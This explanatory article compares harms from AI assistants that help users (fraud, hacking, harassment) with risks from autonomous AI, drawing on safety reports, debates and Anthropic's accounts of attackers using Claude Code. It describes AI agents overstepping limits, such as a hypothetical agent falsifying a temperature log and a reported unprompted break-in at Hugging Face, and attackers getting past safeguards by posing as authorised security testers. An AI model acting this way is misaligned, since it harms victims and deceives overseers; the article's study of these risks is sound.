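# Near-term harms from AI assistants that help users cause harm, compared with the risks of autonomous AI

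## Harm done with an AI assistant and harm done by an AI system on its own

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. Some people use assistants to break into computers, defraud strangers, harass acquaintances or plan violence. Others come to harm, or cause it, because they failed to check an answer or supervise a task they had delegated. A separate worry is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe on its own while pursuing something nobody asked for. Many writers on AI policy think harm done with assistants is the nearer danger. Critics reply that warnings about this harm can serve large AI companies that want rules their rivals cannot meet, which would be regulatory capture.

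### Who supplied the harmful aim

In misuse, a person intends harm and uses an AI system to bring it about. For example, a man who wants to empty pensioners' accounts might ask an assistant to write to them in the style of their bank. Careless use causes unintended harm because the user trusts the system too much or delegates too much to it. A shop owner might give an assistant full access to her files and ask it to clear out duplicates, and it might delete three years of invoices. Autonomous-system risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing something no user or developer asked for. A warehouse manager might put a system in charge of cutting the electricity bill, and the system might lock the night staff out of the heating controls and falsify the temperature log.

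The fault in the warehouse is usually called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes two ways it can arise (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The system may be given a goal that poorly matches what people want, such as a low electricity bill when they want a well-run warehouse. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

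The shop owner's assistant also did something she did not want, so unwanted behavior alone does not separate her case from the warehouse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish such cases by whether the system knows it is causing harm. They call it misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake if it does not know, as when an agent burns out a power line because it was unaware the line needed maintenance. They use "knowing" very broadly, so a falsified log would be strong evidence of it but is not required. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary testing and gradual release to deal with most of them. They also limit the plan to harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, which excludes lost invoices even across many shops.

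Someone can be to blame for harm that nobody intended. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, one commenter placed harm from negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah wrote there that calling something an accident does not absolve anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

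AI agents make it harder to separate harm done with an assistant from harm done by a system on its own. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own with tools, such as running code or using a browser. Suppose a thief names a company and tells an agent to get into its payroll system. The agent looks for a way in, writes programs and drops the ones that fail, working overnight while the thief sleeps. This is still misuse even though the agent did nearly all the work, because the thief chose the victim and wanted the harm. How much a system does unaided is a separate question from where the aim came from. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also separate the two in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they explain that misuse can start from a system that works as its makers intended and can do severe harm with very little autonomy.

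Both kinds of harm can also occur in one event. If the thief's agent attacked a second company without being asked, because that made its original task easier, the second attack would be autonomous harm within an act of misuse. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm may worsen the other. A perfectly obedient assistant would never falsify a temperature log on its own initiative, but it would write a fraudster's letters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think a method could in principle reduce the risk from misalignment without doing so. The effect of alignment on misuse depends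 largely on whose intentions the system follows. An assistant that refuses to help the fraudster is following its developer's intentions rather than its user's.

### From malicious use to three categories

The current terms for these two kinds of harm developed over about eight years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) loosely defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, group or society. It distinguished this from unintended harm, which it described as the subject of AI safety research.

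Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most analysts divided the field into misuse risk, where people use AI unethically, and accident risk, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They thought this division too narrow because it covers only the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a structural perspective, in which analysts study how competition and incentives raise a risk before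 any person or machine fails.

Bengio and colleagues now sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using a system to cause harm on purpose. Malfunctions range from false information and faulty code to loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society, such as lost jobs or a weakened ability to think for oneself. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model.)

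Misuse is harm done with an AI assistant, while autonomous-system risk concerns harm done by an AI system on its own. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025, and they report deep disagreement among experts about whether systems ever will. They have no separate category for careless use. They class bad advice as a malfunction and excessive trust in a machine's output as a systemic risk, and they discuss emotional dependence on a chatbot partly in the chapter on malicious use, even though it can arise without anyone intending harm. Anyone who counts harms under these three headings will split careless use among them and may underrate it.

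### What an assistant adds

Knowledge may be the least important help an assistant gives someone who wants to cause harm, since much of what it can explain is also on the web. It is still the help that people fear most often. Skill is harder to look up, and a person who has read about a method may still be unable to carry it out. An assistant can make up for some of the training that person lacks by writing working code or finding out why an attempt failed.

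AI assistants can also reduce the labour needed to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one recipient. Someone had to pick a worthwhile target, study that person's friends and colleagues and write something plausible, so fraudsters had to choose between a few good attempts and many crude ones. Software that does the research and writing weakens that trade-off, and the fraudster does not need to speak the victim's language. Because software is easy to copy, one person can also make many attempts quickly and at the same time, including against people who were previously not worth the effort. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of the DeepMind plan, adds that harmful acts may become harder to detect and that the institutions that defend against them need time to adapt.

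Encouragement from an AI assistant affects a user's willingness to cause harm rather than their ability to do so. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and one side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI products built to hold users' attention reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to make people more willing to cause harm for a different reason, by distancing them psychologically from their victims. Someone who uses a machine to harm a victim neither sees the victim nor risks being recognized, and may therefore do something they would otherwise have been unwilling to do.

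### Uplift, marginal risk and the baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Most of the difficulty is in specifying those other means. If researchers gave a hard task to several groups of 100 beginners, 5 might succeed with no help, 30 with a web browser, 38 with a browser and last year's free model, and 40 with a browser and the new model. The new model's uplift would then be 35 percentage points over no help, 10 over the browser alone and 2 over the browser with last year's model. All three figures would be correct, so an uplift figure is meaningful only if the researchers state the baseline.

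The word "uplift" is also ambiguous because safety researchers use it for a gain in ability that creates or worsens a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any gain. An "uplift study" may therefore have measured a danger or a benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a plainer description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison.

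Even a stated baseline may change. Safety trials often compare people who have an assistant with a control group that has only the internet. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, warns that search engines now include AI. Participants in the control group may also consult a commercial assistant at home. If that help works, the control group does better and the measured uplift shrinks, which is a problem for any trial of beginners in biology.

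Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. It differs from uplift because it takes defences into account. An assistant might double a fraudster's output and add little risk, if mail filters catch the new messages as easily as the old. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure with six steps:

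1. Name the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without the model.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six had not, by themselves, shown any added risk, though the dangers they described may still be real.

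They reached opposite conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for software that searches programs for security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo editing had long made such images possible, but people could now adapt an open model to a particular victim, pass it to others with no expertise and run it on a laptop, and there was plenty of evidence that people were doing this.

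A finding of low marginal risk applies to particular models at a particular time. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from security flaws to be low, on the stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By the end of 2025 that assumption was in doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and that criminal groups were actively using general-purpose AI. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

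Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide risk that builds up over time. If each of ten releases adds 2% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks harmless, but the total risk rises by about 22%. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on marginal risk alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. The six-step method from Kapoor and colleagues also covers only deliberate misuse and expressly excludes scenarios in which AI takes over, so it cannot be used to determine whether harmful help or autonomous AI is the greater danger.

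### Safeguards and open-weight models

Some safeguards limit harmful help by shaping the model itself. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, although filtering so much data is costly and prone to error. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, which deters casual users, but determined ones keep finding ways around refusals. Efforts to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability have not yet proved robust.

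Other safeguards surround the model. Automatic filters check requests and responses and block those that look harmful. Companies monitor customers' requests for signs of malicious use, and can close an account or, in a grave case, tell the police. Monitoring is difficult because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same from a security engineer as from a criminal. Companies can also reserve risky capabilities for customers they have vetted. Since every safeguard lets some harmful use through, developers combine several, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

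Most of these measures do little to prevent harm from careless use. The shop owner's request was innocent, so there was no reason for a filter to block it. A confirmation step before deletion might have saved her invoices, though people who supervise machines tend to approve actions too readily. A sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can touch, might also have saved them. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring.

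The outer safeguards depend on where the model runs. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, on computers it controls. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can log it, filter it or cut the user off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. When users run it on their own machines, their requests never reach the developer, so it can't log or filter them or ban the user. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can retrain it to remove them. The developer also can't recall the files. A website that hosts them can take them down, which stops some casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. As a partial exception, Kapoor and colleagues note that some people run open models through specialised hosting companies, and a developer could arrange monitoring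 with those companies.

Open release lets outside researchers examine a model, hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to their own language. But a legal duty to monitor users would be easy for closed developers to meet and nearly impossible for open ones, which is central to the charge of regulatory capture. Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests in late 2025. If that gap holds, an ability that a closed developer restricts today will be available without safeguards in about a year. Protections added early in development survive a download best. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may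 also remove some useful abilities.

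## The argument that harmful help is the nearer danger

People who worry first about harmful help from AI assistants usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Some people already want to steal, harass or kill.
2. An AI system needs less capability to help such a person than to do comparable harm alone, against human efforts to control it.
3. AI systems have already given such help.
4. Harmful help is therefore the nearer danger and deserves attention first.

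The first premise is hard to dispute. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own, something must first go wrong with the goals it pursues. Harmful help doesn't require that failure, because a user such as a fraudster already has the harmful aim.

The second premise depends on how much of the work the human does. A fraudster who uses an assistant chooses the victims, opens the bank account, watches for the police and decides when to stop. The assistant only has to write convincing letters. A system working alone would have to do all of this, as well as obtain money and computers and keep its developer from noticing and switching it off. But the comparison works only for harms of similar size. An agent needs quite modest abilities to wreck a company's files by itself, perhaps no more than an assistant needs to help a thief. The premise is most plausible for catastrophes, because a system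 trying to cause one alone would have to overcome organised resistance.

There is plenty of evidence for the third premise. Hackers have used Claude and other models in their attacks, and Kapoor and colleagues found that people were adapting open models to make fake sexual images. None of these cases came close to causing mass death, so they support the argument much better when it is about ordinary crime than when it is about catastrophe.

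### Three meanings of "nearer"

"Nearer" can mean that people have already observed the harm, that the harm is more likely in the next few years, or that it requires less capable AI. A danger can be nearer in one of these senses but not the others.

Until July 2026, recorded cases clearly supported the view that harmful help was the nearer danger. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Autonomous harm is therefore no longer hypothetical, although misuse has been documented for longer.

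The probability of a catastrophe depends on people as well as on AI capability. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, notes that cyberattacks are commonplace while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. Someone planning one of these rare attacks needs more than information. They also need materials and a way to make and spread a weapon undetected. A catastrophe may therefore become possible at a fairly low level of AI capability but remain improbable for years.

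The claim about capability only concerns the order in which the two dangers would arise. If one model makes catastrophic misuse possible and its successor makes an autonomous catastrophe possible a few months later, those months would be of little use to researchers who need several years to learn how to control the second model.

### Who makes the argument

In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, criticized the attention that safety researchers give to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Even on the path to AGI, he wrote, "the most immediate danger would still be misuses of non-superintelligent AI by humans".

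He asks readers to imagine that someone invents AGI at a time T, say 2040, and to consider the world one year earlier. AI systems are already very capable, but he assumes they still do not act for themselves, so some person, company or government controls them. He calls this controller Corporation X. Before AGI existed, Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to, or damage democracy without meaning to, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became extreme. He doubts that a rival Corporation Y would restrain it, since competition could make both more ruthless.

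Human misuse comes first in this thought experiment because Acemoglu stipulates it. The one-year lead is his chosen vantage point, not an estimate. He adds that if AI systems became "self-acting" before AGI, T would be the day that happened. By that definition, the attack on Hugging Face arguably means T has already passed.

Corporation X also differs greatly from a fraudster with a chatbot because it controls the model. Acemoglu points out that safeguards built into a model would not stop the company that controls it. He wants stronger institutions to constrain technology companies and hold governments to account. His article therefore gives little support for tighter filters on ordinary users.

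In 2024 Daron Acemoglu thought it "highly unlikely" that AI was on the path to AGI. He has since become more impressed by the technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports him saying that you must have "your head in the sand" to call today's AI a stochastic parrot, meaning a program that only strings together plausible words. But he also refused to assume everything would work out, and warned that mass joblessness could end liberal democracy.

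Michael Nielsen likewise argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than a machine escaping control. He thinks many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole.

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives priority to "more urgent" risks but does not single out misuse. Its reasons are that resources are limited and that AI capable of threatening humanity looked remote. It still supports research on misalignment in current models, which might provide clues to the more distant problem.

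The claim that such AI is remote has become harder to defend. The commentary cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, and it stressed how poorly models reasoned and planned. About a year later, the essay from the OpenAI and Harvard researcher cited an OpenAI model that had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, with reasoning that took 125 pages to summarize. Limited resources are still a reason to set priorities, but they do not show which danger should come first.

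Some people who write on AI safety forums put misuse first even though they take autonomous AI seriously. They argue that catastrophic misuse requires less advanced technology, so society has to deal with it sooner. A human can plan ahead and decide when to hide, so the system only has to do the skilled work. Others on the same forums reply that misuse threatens extinction only once AI is very powerful, and by then a system acting on its own is a threat too. According to its *Position Paper*, AlgorithmWatch concentrates on present and near-future problems but also takes long-term risks seriously.

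### Frequent small losses and one very large loss

The nearer danger can still be the smaller one. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a blog post answering an earlier Acemoglu article, objects that harm from AI today is no evidence against greater harm later. This objection is compatible with all three premises and applies only to the step from "nearer" to "deserves attention first".

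Some invented numbers show how much depends on that step. Suppose misuse causes 10,000 incidents a year at an average cost of $50,000 each, for a total of $500 million. Suppose also that an autonomous system might cause a single event costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that event in any year is its probability multiplied by $1 trillion. The two expected losses are equal when

probability × $1 trillion = $500 million,

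which gives a probability of 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000. Above that figure the rare event has the larger expected loss, even though in almost every year it does not happen.

Nobody can measure such a probability. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.05% a year, almost exactly the break-even point; over a decade, it is about 0.5% a year, or ten times that point. But the figure is an opinion, and it is conditional on AI reaching human level.

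The comparison also changes over time. In the table below, the probability starts at 0.01% and doubles every year, while the number and cost of incidents stay the same.

| Year | Loss from incidents | Probability of the large event | Expected loss from the large event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | 0.01% | $100 million |
| 2 | $500 million | 0.02% | $200 million |
| 3 | $500 million | 0.04% | $400 million |
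| 4 | $500 million | 0.08% | $800 million |
| 5 | $500 million | 0.16% | $1.6 billion |

The expected loss from the large event overtakes the expected loss from incidents in year 4. Work on a safety measure that takes three years to develop would have to begin in year 1 to be ready by then, when the expected loss from misuse is still five times as large. If losses from incidents also grew by half each year, the crossover would move to year 7, and if they doubled each year, it would never happen. A probability also cannot keep doubling for long, because one that began at 0.05% would pass 100% in its twelfth year.

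The $500 million may also overstate the harm that AI adds. If four-fifths of those incidents would have happened without AI, the marginal harm is only $100 million and the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. The example also treats catastrophe only as a risk of autonomous AI, although a person could use AI to cause a $1 trillion loss too. The expected loss from such misuse should be added to the misuse total.

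Even correct totals would not show where to spend the next dollar, because some harms are easier to prevent than others. If $10 million spent on better bank checks prevented 5% of the incidents, it would save $25 million a year. The same sum spent on monitoring agents would save an expected $50 million a year if it cut a 0.05% annual probability by a tenth. Monitoring would then be the better purchase even though the two dangers are equally large, but slightly different numbers would make it the worse one.

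Measuring harm in money leaves out much of it at both ends of the scale. A $50,000 loss may ruin a pensioner but barely affect a bank. Someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself passed around at work may lose no money at all. At the other extreme, $1 trillion is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and the world could recover from losing it. Because it could not recover from extinction, or perhaps from a permanent loss of control, $1 trillion is far too low a figure for either.

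People can learn from harms they recover from. Banks, for example, can study each fraud and change their checks. *AGI Ruin*, a forum essay on why its author expects AGI to be lethal, contrasts the unlimited retries that scientists usually have with a problem they must solve on the "first critical try". If that is right, a government can begin with misuse but cannot safely finish with it before starting on autonomous AI. A catastrophe that a person causes with AI may also allow no second attempt.

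In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the OpenAI and Harvard researcher is more hopeful about getting some warning. The researcher argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task. A model may follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks rules the user took for granted. It does not generally pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use AI systems to monitor one another without expecting them to conspire. The researcher concedes that scheming may emerge in more capable models, and that bounded misalignment could itself do extreme harm where the stakes are high.

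### When the assistant becomes an agent

The second premise weakens as assistants become agents, because the difference in capability between helping with fraud and committing it alone shrinks. If an assistant can only write letters, the fraudster has to do everything else. An agent that can find victims, write to them, answer their doubts and move the money has most of the abilities it would need to commit fraud on its own, though it may still have no inclination to do so.

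Richard Ngo, drawing on research done at OpenAI, goes further in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that once AI systems are agents, misusing one will mostly mean giving it a goal to pursue on its own. After that first step, he expects events to look much the same as if the system had chosen the goal itself.

Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers need much of the same machinery to monitor users as to monitor a model's behaviour. Detecting whether a model is hiding an intention to change course resembles detecting a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a model behave very differently. A message from one AI system that made another do something bad would work like a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards.

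For governance, Ngo suggests thinking about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often would not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge, and he thinks the coalition's size matters more. Fear of terrorists with biological weapons is a reason to restrict open models, while fear of states with such weapons may be a reason to release the models, because states will have powerful AI anyway and open models could help defenders.

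This frame suits large, hostile projects, but it leaves out most of the harm that assistants now help people cause. Someone who uses a chatbot to harass a former partner, for example, is not trying to grab power. The source of the harmful aim also affects which remedy will work. If a customer supplied the aim, the developer can close the account and the police can make an arrest, but if it came from a fault in the model, closing one account leaves the same fault in every other copy.

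### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Ngo's examples suggest that work against one danger helps with the other, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a conflict between addressing the two. They argue that a misaligned AGI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned AGI would give great power to whoever it obeys, including people who should not have it. They see a possible way out, since alignment comes in degrees and a system could be aligned with everyone's interests.

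Serious misuse is also easier when a system follows its operators' wishes as they change, because they can steer it through a long and complicated plan. If the system stays fixed on what they wanted at the start, they may lose control of it halfway through. That makes a long criminal plan harder to carry out, but it also turns an aligned system into a misaligned one.

Proponents of this argument say that the methods developers use to make models useful can also help people cause harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Developers typically use this method to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but a more helpful and honest model will also give better answers to someone who asks for dangerous information. Another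 method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly, and an operator can use it to make the model either more or less honest.

One can test the claim by following an imaginary model through its training and asking at each stage what a fraudster could do with it:

- After its initial training, the model merely continues whatever text it receives. A patient fraudster may get a usable letter out of it after many attempts.
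- The developer trains it to follow instructions, and now it writes the letter on request. At this stage alignment training has plainly made misuse easier.
- The developer trains it to refuse fraud. Fewer fraudsters get their letter, so the same kind of training has now made misuse harder.
- The developer publishes the weights. With a small amount of further training, a fraudster can remove the refusals and keep the helpfulness.

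Feedback training can increase or reduce misuse, depending on what the developer rewards and who else can retrain the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that harmlessness training counteracts misuse, but reply that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. That is probably true, but few customers would pay for such a model. The realistic alternative to an assistant that refuses some requests is an equally helpful one that refuses none, and harmlessness training makes an assistant less dangerous than that.

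Their claim also rests on reasoning about how the methods work, not on experimental results. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and focus on future AGI, though they think a milder version of the trade-off may apply to current systems. An experiment could test the claim by giving testers the same harmful tasks and several versions of one model, each trained differently, and counting how often the testers succeed with each version.

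If training gave an AGI a firm goal of resisting misuse, the AGI would be hard to turn to bad ends, but it might also be hard to correct if its judgment were poor. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* raises this objection to relying on an AI system's good character to stop a government or company from seizing power. The system would need the freedom to defy its operators, and it would often know too little about the wider situation to use that freedom well. The essay instead favors giving courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI tools for oversight.

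Some measures can reduce both dangers without making a model more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, and on methods of controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems. They also expect benefits from less racing between competitors, outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm. This is compatible with Ngo's view, because most of his examples concern monitoring and detection, while the conflict between reducing one danger and reducing the other arises mainly from methods that let operators steer a model more precisely.

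If only a few vetted organisations can use the strongest models, outsiders have less chance to misuse them, but those organisations, which would include Acemoglu's Corporation X, gain power over everyone else.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about autonomous AI do harm by drawing attention away from present problems. Blake Richards and colleagues, writing in Noema in 2023, argued that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The editors of *Nature* urged people that year to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is a response to that view.

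One proposed explanation for how fear of rogue AI could distract people from nearer harms is that they have a "finite pool of worry", an idea from the psychologist Elke Weber. *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) uses this idea to argue that vivid stories about killer machines may leave people with too little worry for climate change. But even if worry is finite, people who worry more about rogue AI need not worry less about AI fraud. They could worry less about something unrelated, or become warier of AI in general.

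Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

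As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
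|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 in perceived capability remained significant after the correction, and a rise is the opposite of what distraction would produce. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

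These results count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. They cannot rule out a slower effect from years of coverage, since participants read the headlines once and answered in the same survey. The immediate harms also included bias and job losses, so the experiments did not isolate concern about misuse. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

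The risk of extinction may hold public attention less well than other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see how the story involves them. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

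Regulators and funders might behave differently from survey participants because they have to divide limited time and money. Their record was mixed in 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a statement on extinction risk. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects connected with existential danger, though the organisers said other forums were better placed to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers.

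## Hackers who used Claude and other models

Much of the public evidence about hacking with AI comes from the companies that sell the models. These companies can see what customers ask a model to do, which victims and police usually cannot. They see much less of what happens afterwards, and they decide which cases to publish. Google and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have each described operations in enough detail to show how people and AI models divided the work.

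### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations in several countries and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic estimated in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

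The criminal set the goal, pretended to be doing authorised work and gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, wrote malicious software and copied patients' records, bank details and Social Security numbers. It also made choices one might expect the criminal to make, such as which data to take. It analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes, with demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

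Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a filter for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It did not say how many victims paid. The instructions and ransom notes in its report are simulated examples, so outsiders cannot examine the originals.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation by a group it named GTG-1002, which it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

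People built a software framework around Claude Code, picked the targets and passed the work off as legitimate security testing. Groups of agents then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data they found by its value to an intelligence service. The agents needed human approval before they began an attack, before they used stolen passwords to get further into a network and before they made the final transfer of data out of it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

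Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

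### Doubts about the GTG-1002 report

Many security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same people have been in their networks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the methods were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that the security company Volexity had published such traces a month earlier, in a report on a different group that it believed was using language models.

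Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That would help those partners defend themselves, but it didn't help hospitals or ministries that weren't given the indicators, and the public had to rely on Anthropic's word. The company's September 2026 misuse report partly meets the objection by listing indicators for several cases, but not for GTG-1002.

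Researchers also doubted how much the AI had contributed. Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on steps of the intrusions. Anthropic's shorter summary applies the same percentage to the whole campaign, a broader claim that is harder to defend. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. He also said that after the model surveyed a target, a person had to review the results before it could test the target's defences. If the percentage leaves out building the framework, it understates how much the hackers had to do.

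Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done as well with ordinary tools. The closest Klein came to answering this was to estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but he did not publish his reasoning.

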